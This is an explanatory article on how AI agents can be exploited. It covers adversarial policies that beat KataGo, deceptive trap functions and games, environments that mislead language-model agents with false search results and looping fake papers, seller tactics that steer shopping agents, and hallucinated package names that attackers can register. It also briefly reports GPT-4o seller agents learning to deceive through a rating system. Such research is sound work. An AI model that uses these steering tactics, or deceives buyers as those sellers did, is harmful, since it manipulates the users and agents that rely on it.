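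The program lost to Li after falling behind in the Flying Dagger, the complicated opening that had troubled earlier programs. KataGo had learned to handle it from positions its developers constructed by hand, but the new program had no such help. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the rematch. So a second known weakness had reappeared in a different type of network trained by the same general method.

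Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. In self-play, an agent's only opponent is a copy of itself, with the same strength and the same way of choosing moves. If neither copy tries to capture a large ring, neither learns that such a ring is in danger. Both can keep improving at the positions they reach while still misjudging rings, because neither exploits the other's mistake.

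*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) has a much simpler example. In one experiment, two agents move around a space without seeing each other's position. An agent trained by self-play earned a reward of 240 when paired with its own copy but only 4.6 when paired with an adversary. The adversary had found that the agent relied on both players circling each other clockwise. This convention worked perfectly with a partner that shared it, so self-play did not push the agent to learn anything else.

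But self-play cannot fully explain the Go programs' weakness either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. One was purely convolutional, and the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The researchers took 24 positions from the cyclic adversary's games in which a ring had already formed and had each network play on from each position 30 times. The convolutional network lost 70.4 percent of its 720 games, and the mixed network lost 23.9 percent.

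These results complicate the case because a network that learned only from human games can also misjudge rings. The human games may have contained too few large rings to learn from, just as self-play games may have. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited the flaw, which suggests that the positions seldom come up in normal play. However, Ju and colleagues started from existing rings, so their test does not show how easily the adversary could have led either network into forming one.

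Second, the type of network seems to affect how severe the weakness is, even if the weakness does not require convolution. The improvement may be partly due to the choice of opponent, since Ju and colleagues did not train the adversary further against their networks. The vision transformer tested by Tseng and colleagues also looked fairly safe until the adversary adapted to it.

A shortage of examples does not fully explain the weakness. KataGo's developers began adding cyclic positions to its training in late 2022, but adversaries that adapted to the later versions could still beat them with new kinds of ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore also raise the possibility that the fault lies in deep learning generally rather than in this training method. They suggest other training methods that might avoid the problem, such as preparing an agent for a variety of opponents, but did not test them.

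Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and the other with a gap in it. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer and then differed sharply in a few places in the next one. A version of KataGo trained on cyclic positions differed from the original in much the same places. This suggests that those parts of the network play a role in how it judges rings, but it doesn't explain why training shaped them that way.

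KataGo has since moved to transformers. According to its training website, the program has supported them since July 2026, its main training run began adopting them in August, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer. AI Sensei, a service that analyzes Go games, announced in *Transformers are here* that it had switched its servers to the strongest of these networks within about a week of their release. Any weakness in that network would have reached all of its users at once.

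The new networks' ratings are weak evidence about whether they still misjudge rings, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks, none of which trains to exploit the others. The original KataGo would have looked equally safe by this measure. The vision transformer's losses are a good reason not to assume that changing the network has solved the problem, but only training a new adversary against the current networks could show whether it has.

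### Equal strength, unequal exploitability

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so evidence from other games is valuable. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, 2026) compared agents for a card game designed for AI competitions. Players cannot see each other's hands, and a battle begins with about 2¹⁰¹ possible arrangements of the hidden cards.

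The reigning champion, ByteRL, uses a network without search. Rubin built a rival that uses search to plan its whole turn. It samples many possible versions of the opponent's hidden cards, simulates the opponent's reply to each plan in each version, and chooses the plan with the best average result. In the strictest test, the rival beat ByteRL in 51.35 percent of 10,000 games. Without search, the rival's network won 26.8 percent.

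There is a theoretical reason to distrust this kind of search: within each guess, it plans as if it could see the cards, which a real player cannot do. Rubin therefore wanted to know whether what made the rival stronger had also made it easier to exploit. Following a method that Haluška and Schmid published in 2024, Rubin trained a separate attacker against a frozen copy of each agent until the attacker stopped improving.

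| Defending agent | Games won against ByteRL | Games lost to its trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | about 50% | 90.1% |
| Search, first setting | 50.5% | 61.9% |
| Search, second setting | 56.6% | 69.3% |

ByteRL and the first search agent were about even against each other, but their results differed by 28 points against attackers trained to beat them. The second search agent did better than the first against ByteRL but worse against the attacker trained against it.

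The comparison in the table is inexact because the two search agents were set up differently in the two sets of games. Against ByteRL, they differed in what they assumed about the opponent's deck. Against the attackers, both knew the deck, but the first considered 16 versions of the hidden cards and the second considered 64. Rubin also trained only one attacker per agent, so the seven-point difference between the search agents could easily be due to chance. The 28-point gap is much larger, but it also comes from single runs. Rubin did not attack the agent from the 10,000-game test, but expects it to be more exploitable than the ones in the table.

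Even with these limits, the result agrees with the evidence from Go. Search made agents harder to exploit in both games, but the attackers still won most of the time. In the prompt-injection competition described earlier, more capable language models were not reliably more robust. The games between ByteRL and the first search agent gave no reason to prefer either one, although one of them lost nine games in ten to an opponent that had learned to exploit it.

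## Can the structure of an environment alone mislead an agent?

KataGo and ByteRL lost to opponents that had trained against them. But an agent can also fail without an opponent, even in an environment that contains no false information, if the steps that look best lead away from the best result.

### The trap function

Researchers who study search methods often picture a problem as a landscape. Each possible solution is a place, similar solutions lie close together, and height represents the quality of a solution. The biologist Sewall Wright introduced this picture, the fitness landscape, in 1932 to describe evolution. The simplest way to search such a landscape is hill climbing, which repeatedly makes the small change that helps most and stops when no change helps. This works well if the way up leads to the highest peak, but in a deceptive landscape, local improvements lead away from the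 best solution.

Genetic algorithms combine pieces of good solutions. In 1987, David Goldberg gave the original definition of deception for these algorithms: a problem is deceptive if the pieces that look best separately do not combine into the best solution (recounted in *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley, 2011).

The standard example is the trap function. In the version that *Fitness inheritance in the Bayesian optimization algorithm* uses, a solution is a string of four bits, each 0 or 1. If u is the number of ones, the score is

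score(u) = 4 if u = 4, and 3 − u otherwise.

| Number of ones | Strings | Score | Where a hill climber ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0000 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0000 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0000 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1111 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1111 |

The four strings one bit away from the best string, 1111, are the worst. A hill climber that always makes the best single-bit change reaches 1111 from only 5 of the 16 possible starting strings. From the other 11, each improvement changes a 1 to a 0, and the climber stops at 0000.

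Joining ten such blocks and adding their scores gives a 40-bit problem with a highest score of 40. The problem has 1,024 strings that no single-bit change can improve, and only one of them scores 40. From a random start, the climber solves all ten blocks with probability (5/16)¹⁰, or about 9 in a million. Its average score is still about 33, so someone who saw only the score would have little reason to suspect a problem.

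Averages are misleading too. Among the 16 possible strings in a block, those starting with 0 average 1.5 and those starting with 1 average 1.125. Strings starting with 00 average 2, compared with 1.25 for 11, and strings starting with 000 average 2.5, compared with 2 for 111. The advantage of ones appears only when a method considers all four bits together. To improve, a climber stuck at 0000 would also have to change all four at once. *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) points out that such a jump becomes exponentially less likely as the blocks get longer.

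Yet the problem is easy for anyone who knows where the blocks are, because trying all 16 settings of each block takes only 160 trials. Some search methods try to learn which bits belong together. *iBOA* (Pelikan, Sastry and Goldberg, 2008), for example, describes a method that models the dependencies between bits and generates new solutions from that model. The trap function is therefore deceptive only for methods with a particular inductive bias, the assumption that each bit, or each small group of bits, can be judged separately. Researchers designed it to violate that assumption. *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution* describes such functions as adversarially designed and perhaps the hardest test of an algorithm.

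### Searching for novelty instead of the goal

Researchers have disagreed about how much deception matters outside such constructed examples. Lehman and Stanley cite one researcher who concluded that all challenging problems involve some deception, and others who thought its importance was exaggerated. They tested a more natural problem, in which a simulated robot had to navigate a maze.

A neural network controlled the robot, using sensors that detected the distance to nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm bred new networks from those with the highest scores. In one version, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the goal. But the mazes had dead ends that ran close to the goal, and a robot in one of them had to move away from the goal to make progress.

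Lehman and Stanley compared this with novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards robots for finishing somewhere new. The novelty of a robot x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k robots, past or present, whose final positions were closest to its own. A third version assigned scores at random.

| What the score rewarded | Medium maze, runs solved | Average robots tested before success | Hard maze, runs solved |
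|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | not reported | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing at random. Novelty search did better because it gave little reward for finishing in a dead end where many robots had already finished.

Novelty search's success as a remedy depended on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, it succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in 2 of 100, so the difference could be chance. Without those walls, robots could keep finishing in new places outside the maze without learning anything about getting through it.

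Someone must also decide which differences count as novel. When the researchers compared robots only by their final distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because robots equally far from the goal counted as the same even if they were in different parts of the maze. But recording up to 200 positions along each robot's route, instead of only the last, did not significantly hurt performance, even though it vastly increased the number of ways robots could differ.

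### Games built around particular weaknesses

A designer could also build a problem that exploits a program's habit of seeking novelty. Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Deceptive Games* that a game could punish exploration, but the games they built target other shortcuts that game-playing programs take.

In these games, a program can see the whole state and simulate the result of an action before taking it. With unlimited computing power, it could examine every sequence of actions, so no arrangement of rewards could mislead it. Real programs can examine only some of them, and they choose which ones by making assumptions. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of trap, each built to violate one of these assumptions.

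| Trap | Assumption it violates | Example | Successful runs, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greed | Taking rewards now leads to the highest total | In *SisterSaviour*, killing a hostage earns 2 points and rescuing one earns 1, but only a player who rescues all three can defeat enemies worth 14 points | 14 |
| Smoothness | Good solutions lie near other good solutions | In *DeceptiZelda*, a short, safe route leads to a small reward, while the route to a large reward passes deadly enemies | 4 |
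| Generality | An object that was good before will be good again | In *WaferThinMints*, each item eaten earns a point until the tenth kills the player | 235 |

The researchers tested 36 programs from a competition to play previously unseen games. Each program played every level ten times, and a run counted as successful if it met the researchers' standard for taking the best path. The table shows results for the first level of each game.

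No program succeeded on all 11 levels. The best three each succeeded at least once on eight. IceLab, which came first overall, met the standard in only 2 of its 10 runs of *Butterflies*, a game that rewards players for delaying victory. A simple program called Greedy Search met it in 9 of 10, though it came 33rd overall and succeeded on only one other level. In a second experiment, programs based on genetic algorithms did better than most at *DeceptiZelda* but worse than tree-search programs at *SisterSaviour*. Anderson and colleagues conclude that they could build a game to defeat any program on their list, and that a game's difficulty depends partly on the player.

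They also argue that more sophisticated programs are more vulnerable to specific deceptions, because these programs assume more about what games are usually like. The rankings support this only weakly. IceLab and another program that had never placed above tenth in the competition came first and third. But the six programs that usually did best in the competition all finished in the top 15, and the simplest search programs finished last. The competition also ranked programs by a different method.

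It is also not always clear why a program failed. Three otherwise capable programs almost never succeeded at the first level of *WaferThinMints*, and the researchers infer that these programs had formed a general rule about the items. That may be right, but several simple tree-search programs also failed every time, and the researchers themselves say that tree search does not generalize from one situation to another.

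### Finding the weak spots of trained agents

Anderson and colleagues could design traps around known methods such as tree search, but it is harder to know in advance what a neural network has learned. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) used deceptive games to study agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. The paper describes problems such as delayed rewards and situations that undermine an agent's generalizations.

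A program can also search for the situations in which an agent errs. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) did this in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* with TiZero, an agent that plays simulated 11-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days, partly by self-play, and had beaten earlier methods by a large margin.

Their method, MADRID, starts with random positions for the ball and players, changes them slightly and keeps the settings that reveal the largest errors. Ideally, it would compare TiZero with a perfect player in each setting, but nobody has one. It instead used 51 substitutes: 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple programs that come with the game. The size of an error was

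V(substitute, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

where V is 1 if the first team scores the next goal, −1 if the second team does and 0 if neither scores in time. A positive result means that the substitute did better than TiZero from the same position against the same opponent. To get a varied collection, the method divided the field into 160 cells and kept the worst setting it found for each combination of ball position and substitute.

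TiZero was stronger than all the substitutes in random settings, but a substitute did better in about 90 percent of the settings that MADRID produced. As with the rock-heavy player facing random opponents, ordinary testing would have missed the problem. The search also found errors all over the field.

TiZero made some basic errors, such as passing to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shooting into its own goal. Other errors came from habits that usually worked. Its players always sprinted and defended mainly by blocking opponents instead of tackling them, so in one setting an opponent moving slowly with the ball got past three defenders and scored.

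These settings may overstate how much a real opponent could gain. MADRID could place players anywhere, but an opponent in a normal match would have to create those positions through play. Samvelyan and colleagues also averaged each result over only four attempts in a game with a lot of chance, then kept the worst results, so some of the errors may be partly bad luck. The problem with slow opponents is more worrying because any opponent can choose to run slowly.

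In a cooperative game, an agent's partner is part of its environment, and even a competent partner can make the agent fail. The agent from the previous section, described in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, relied on its partner circling clockwise in a cramped kitchen in Overcooked, a game where two cooks prepare dishes together. The paper's coin-collecting game hid the players' positions from each other, but Overcooked did not. The adversarial partner made the agent fail by moving counterclockwise.

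A partner rewarded only for making the team fail learns sabotage, such as standing in front of the plates so that nobody can finish a dish. No agent could do well with such a partner, so a low score would reveal nothing about the agent's habits. The researchers therefore required the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. Moving counterclockwise met this requirement because it works well with a partner that does the same.

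Two agents trained by another method earned 240 when paired with each other, as much as the first agent had earned with its own copy, so the kitchen does not force different agents to clash. The first agent failed because of its habit, and a partner with a different, equally sensible habit was enough to expose the problem.

### False content and traps for language-model agents

A language-model agent that searches the web or a database also moves through an environment, one link or search result at a time. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five such agents in more than 11,000 runs. They altered what the agents' tools returned but, unlike attackers who use prompt injection, added no instructions for the agents.

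The study separates two kinds of attack. In the first, agents judged whether claims were true after reading ten search results, of which one, three or five contained false content. The researchers measured how many of the agents' verdicts were wrong, excluding cases where an agent declined to decide. In the second, agents had only ten tool calls to review the literature on a topic by following references through a network of 9,878 real papers. The researchers had added fake papers whose references led back to one another in a loop. An agent entered this structural trap if it opened a fake paper.

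| Agent | Wrong verdicts with five false results | Entered the trap, all runs | Entered the trap, runs in which it opened a paper and followed references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 5.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% | 98.0% |

Without false content, the agents gave wrong verdicts 4.7 to 14.7 percent of the time. Three false results out of ten did nearly as much damage as five. False content in a neutral news style misled the agents more than formal, citation-heavy writing or rumor did.

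The agents rejected 14.5 percent of true claims phrased with hedges such as "results suggest", compared with 6.8 percent of confidently phrased ones. This finding is tentative because the percentages for each agent imply only about ten errors on hedged claims and five on confident ones.

Llama-3's low rate of entering traps is misleading because the model opened a paper and followed references in only 8 of 450 runs. It entered the trap in 7 of those 8. Zhan and colleagues rightly treat such an agent as untested rather than robust.

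Resisting false content did not reliably protect an agent from the traps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at resisting false content, yet it entered the trap in about half the runs in which it followed references. The researchers' explanation is that a trap depends on which links an agent follows, a different decision from whether to believe false content. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes noted that it could not find the important papers but kept following the fake papers' references. When papers were missing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet more often relied on what it already knew.

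Zhan and colleagues go further and claim that resistance to one attack often makes an agent more vulnerable to the other, but their figures do not show this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best against false content, and it also did best against traps among the agents that used their tools regularly. Qwen2.5 did badly against both.

Their main evidence that the two weaknesses are independent comes from a simple model they trained to predict, from the features of a run, whether one kind of attack would succeed. They then used it to predict the success of the other kind. It scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This suggests that different features matter for the two attacks. It does not rule out that agents good at resisting one are also better than average at resisting the other, and five agents are too few to settle that.

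The researchers repeated the main tests on five newer models, with 100 scenarios each. These models resisted false content better, with the average rate of wrong verdicts falling from 58.4 to 42.5 percent. But they still entered the trap in 72.7 percent of runs, the same as the average for the original agents without Llama-3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest wrong verdicts, 26.3 percent, and entered the trap in 58 percent of runs. GPT-5.2 entered it in 51.1 percent and Qwen3.5 in 99 percent.

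It is less clear how much of this failure is due to structure. The paper describes agents collapsing into infinite loops, but in the original tests, agents returned to a fake paper two or more times in fewer than 1 percent of runs. Agents that entered a trap spent an average of only two steps there, though that was about half of the steps they took through the network. Loops of two, three and five papers wasted similar shares of the agents' effort, perhaps because the agents seldom got far enough for the length to matter.

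The traps also contained false content, since the papers were fake. Convincing fakes drew agents in 55.4 percent of the time and obvious ones 26.4 percent. A filter that rejects improbable-looking text reduced the traps' success rate from 48.5 percent to zero, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks agents completed from 83 to 48 percent. The trap function and *Deceptive Games* are better evidence that structure alone can mislead an agent, because they mislead search methods without any false information.

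## What habits do language-model agents show when they choose and buy?

A seller can often profit from an agent's habits without deceiving it, whereas Zhan and colleagues misled their agents with fake papers and false search results. If an agent tends to buy whatever is in the top row of a page, the seller can pay for a place there, and if it responds to a particular true statement, the seller can make that statement. Neither tactic breaks a shop's rules or gives the agent an instruction.

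### Eight products in a grid

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measures such habits with a mock online shop called ACES. An agent sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and buys one to suit a typical person. The products come from Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines.

For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly assigned three tags: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own endorsement) and a notice that only a few were left. Because positions and tags were random, the researchers could separate their effects from the appeal of the product itself.

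They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and analyzed the purchases with a conditional logit model, a standard way to infer how much weight a buyer gives to each feature. The model assigns product j on page i the score

Uᵢⱼ = β_pos·xᵢⱼ + Σ β_tag·tagᵢⱼ + β_price·ln(priceᵢⱼ) + β_rating·ratingᵢⱼ + β_reviews·ln(reviewsᵢⱼ) + θⱼ + εᵢⱼ

In words, the score adds up the effects of the product's row and column (x), its tags, price, rating and number of reviews, its general appeal (θ) and chance (ε). Each β is a weight estimated from the agent's purchases. If Vᵢⱼ is the score without the chance term, the probability that the agent buys product j is

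P(j) = exp(Vᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Vᵢₖ)

where the sum runs over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, the weight on ratings is 4.913 per star. An extra tenth of a star therefore adds 0.49 to the score, which raises a product's chance of being the one bought from 10 to 15.4 percent.

The estimated weights also imply how often each agent would buy from each position if all eight products were identical. An agent with no position preference would buy from each one 12.5 percent of the time.

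| Agent | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| | Bottom | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| | Bottom | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% |
| | Bottom | 9.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

All three agents favored the top row, but they preferred different columns. The top left corner is by far the best place to sell to GPT-4.1 but slightly worse than average for Claude Sonnet 4, so a seller would need to know which agent is shopping.

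These effects are large compared with that of price. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash it offset only a 17 percent increase. The "Overall Pick" tag raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to between 19.9 and 42.6 percent, depending on the agent. The "Sponsored" tag lowered it to about 8 or 9 percent, but an advertisement could still benefit the seller if it moved the product to the top row.

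Some of these preferences may be sensible, since a shop's endorsement can be a sign of quality. But a product's position was unrelated to its quality in this experiment, and the agents also made plain mistakes. When one product was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7 percent of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15 percent.

Sellers can also adapt their wording to an agent. Allouah and colleagues recorded what each agent bought in 200 trials per category, then had a second language model rewrite the description of one product. They gave this model the page and every product's market share, and instructed it not to invent features. When they repeated the trials with the new description, the product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

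The new description made no significant difference in 18 of the 24 combinations of agent and category, but it raised the product's share by 9 to 23.6 percentage points in the other six. The seller had only one attempt, and no competitor responded. More attempts might have increased the gains, but rewrites by competitors might have canceled them out.

Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced their preference for certain positions. Telling them to ignore position and put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by endorsements, but they still favored some positions. They also did so when given a plain text list instead of a screenshot, so the habit does not come from the visual layout. In the text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 most favored the first position, and Gemini 2.5 Flash most favored the third.

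A model update can change these habits. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row, while the official release favored the top. The update also shifted a substantial share of sales from some products to others, although no seller had changed anything. Sellers who had adapted to the preview version would have had to adapt again.

### Do newer models shop differently?

The same team, led by Besbes and Kanoria, has since applied ACES to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Their poster, which has the same title as the paper, again reports that position preferences differ between models, that sponsored tags reduce sales and that the shop's endorsement increases them. The MIT Media Lab reached similar conclusions with ABxLab, a tool that alters web pages to test how agents react. In more than 80,000 shopping experiments with 17 agents, the order of the products,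 ratings, prices and psychological nudges largely determined what the agents chose. The lab describes the agents as following "brittle simple heuristics".

More reasoning may weaken the effect of a listing's position. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort and compared them with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people did, and a low rank deterred them less. Position affected their choices mainly at lower reasoning effort. A company that reduces reasoning effort to save money may therefore make its agents easier to steer.

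### What one sentence is worth

The share of purchases a product wins can hide how strong a habit is. Once a sentence in a product description wins almost every sale, a more persuasive sentence can hardly win more. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, solved this problem by measuring the effect in money. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The extra price at that point is the sentence's price equivalent, or

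PE = inf { g : S(g) ≤ ½ }

where g is the price increase and S(g) is the share of trials in which the model still chooses the product. The price equivalent is the smallest increase that brings this share down to one half.

The researchers ran 113,472 trials with seven models, using headphones and coffee machines as the products. At equal prices, the models chose the product with an added sentence at least 95 percent of the time for each of six kinds of sentence. These similar rates hid large differences in how much the sentences were worth to the seller, from 1.6 percent of the price for the weakest kind to 21.4 percent for the strongest, or $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones.

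Like exploitability, the price equivalent indicates how much someone who knows an agent's habit could gain from it. But it does not always measure a mistake, because if 10,000 customers really did choose a product, that is some reason to buy it. A clearer test of whether agents make mistakes presented the same return figures in two ways, as the share of buyers who kept the product or the share who sent it back. Agents accepted one of the largest price premiums for the positive version.

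At equal prices, agents chose the product with a low-stock claim even more often than they chose the one with the positive description of returns. But in ACES, a low-stock tag either had no clear effect or reduced sales. The results may differ because Buecheler and colleagues offered two otherwise equally good products, so even a weak reason could decide between them. The products in ACES differed in many ways.

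Each product appeared first in half the trials, so a preference for the first option doesn't distort the average, but the average can hide that preference. A model that always picks the first option would choose each product half the time, as would a model with no preference. Buecheler and colleagues therefore warn against reading a 50 percent result as indifference. If a model does always pick the first option, a platform that controls the order could exploit this to determine every choice the model makes.

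### Taking the first offer

Agents may also have to deal with a seller's agent instead of a web page. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets for contractors and Mexican restaurants. A customer's agent searched for businesses and wrote to some of them. The businesses' agents replied with offers, and the customer's agent paid for the one it chose.

The researchers listed three identical businesses in different orders to test whether the order of search results mattered. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Only Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, had a strong preference, choosing the business listed third 57.1 percent of the time for restaurants and 66.7 percent for contractors.

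The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Across all models, agents took the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and seldom took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but it was only 4.5 times in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 took the first contractor's offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions.

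Taking the first offer hurts a customer only when a better one arrives later. This habit may help explain another of the study's results. When searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers, minus what they paid, fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that some agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted a poor offer because it came early. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more.

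In a separate test by Bansal and colleagues, fake credentials, invented reviews and other manipulation had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a business could still get the agent to buy from it simply by replying first. If many customers used such agents, businesses would have more reason to invest in fast replies than in better service.

The results on search order differ from those in ACES, where GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had clear preferences even in a plain text list. But the agents in ACES bought directly from the list, while those in Magentic Marketplace used it only to see whom they could contact. The same model can have a strong habit in one market and hardly show it in another, so a seller cannot assume that a tactic that worked in one will work in the other.

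### Revealing what the shopper would pay

An agent's behavior can also help a seller decide how much to charge. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a language model shopped for headphones by talking with a seller's agent. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent was told what kind of person the shopper was, such as a consultant who travels often, but was given no budget. In the other half, the agent had a budget and strict instructions to keep that budget secret. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the most the shopper would pay.

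The researchers gave the shoppers limits between $50 and $500. When the agent worked from a description of the shopper, the estimate of the shopper's limit rose by an average of $1.00 for every extra dollar in the actual limit. When the agent had a secret budget, the estimate rose by only 21 cents. Removing details such as the shopper's occupation from the conversations still left a rise of 93 cents, so the agent revealed the limit mainly by how it shopped, for example by which features it asked about.

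Alavi and Nozari argue that this follows from agents doing their job well, because an agent that faithfully represents a thrifty student will shop like one. But they wrote the descriptions to suggest particular price levels, so real requests may reveal less. The estimates also came after the conversations ended, and no seller used them to set a price.

### Profiting from the same habits without an agreement

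Sellers control their product descriptions, and the platform controls the order in which an agent sees the products. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (January 2026), Affonso argued that both can learn to exploit an agent's habits without agreeing to do so. Tacit collusion usually means competitors keeping prices high without an explicit agreement. Affonso calls this version vertical because a platform and its sellers do not compete with each other.

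The argument relies on a simulated market with one platform, six sellers and one buyer. In each round, the platform decides how far its ranking depends on quality and how far on the sellers' payments. It also decides which products to endorse and whether to add a decoy, an option that makes another product look better by comparison. Sellers decide how much to pay for prominence and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions. The platform and sellers use Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which actions pay best. The buyer scores each product as

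Uᵢ = α·qᵢ − β·pᵢ + Bᵢ

where q is quality, p is price, and B adds up the effects of position, endorsement, wording and decoys. The scores become purchase probabilities in the same way as in ACES. Affonso ran 100 simulations of 20,000 rounds each and measured consumer surplus, which here means the quality of the purchased product minus its price.

| Who adapts | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
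| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | −37.1% |

If the first two effects added up, buyers would lose 17.4 percent. They lost more than twice as much because the platform sold the best positions to the highest bidders, and tailored descriptions were most effective in those positions. When the platform ranked by quality instead, the sellers' adaptation helped buyers. Affonso explains this by saying that better sellers can afford to invest more in their descriptions, but tailoring a description costs nothing in the published profit formula. It more likely helped because ranking by quality put the best products where wording had the most effect.

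The buyer in this simulation is a fixed formula, not a language model, and the platform, sellers and market are also modeled. Only the evidence that Affonso used to set the strength of the buyer's habits was measured, and the evidence for the effect of endorsements comes from research on human shoppers. Affonso bases the effect of position partly on an ACES result that agents chose from the top row 77 percent of the time, but that figure is for Claude Sonnet 4. The ACES estimates imply 74 percent for GPT-4.1 and less than 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

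The simulated buyer also gives very little weight to quality and price. On the two combined, the best product scores only 0.054 higher than the worst, while first place in the ranking adds 1.30. The agents in ACES responded much more strongly to prices and ratings than this buyer does. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra harm from joint adaptation fell from 19.7 to 10.6 percentage points, and it almost disappeared with a buyer that had no biases.

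The platform's incentives matter too. In the simulation, it earns a share of the winning seller's payment and loses nothing when buyers get poor products, whereas a real shop could lose customers. The simulation shows that no agreement is necessary if agents have strong habits and the platform loses nothing by exploiting them, but it does not measure how often real markets meet those conditions.

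Another simulation did use language models as the traders. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o sellers learned to exploit a rating system, though enforced guarantees reduced their deception.

### Package names that do not exist

Agents that write software also have predictable preferences. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, surveyed which products models recommend in 161 categories. In 28 of them, all the frontier models surveyed had the same dominant first choice. Models tended to recommend their own developer's coding tool.

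Some of agents' most exploitable defaults are mistakes. Programmers download packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. If an attacker has registered the invented name, anyone who follows the recommendation installs the attacker's code. Registering an unused name is generally allowed, but publishing malware under it is not.

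Spracklen and others (2025) examined 576,000 code samples from 16 models and found that, on average, 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names, and for 81 percent of these, no other model produced the same name.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested the same prompts on five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models invented between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of their package mentions, about the same as commercial models two years earlier. DeepSeek's open-weight model was no longer much worse than the others.

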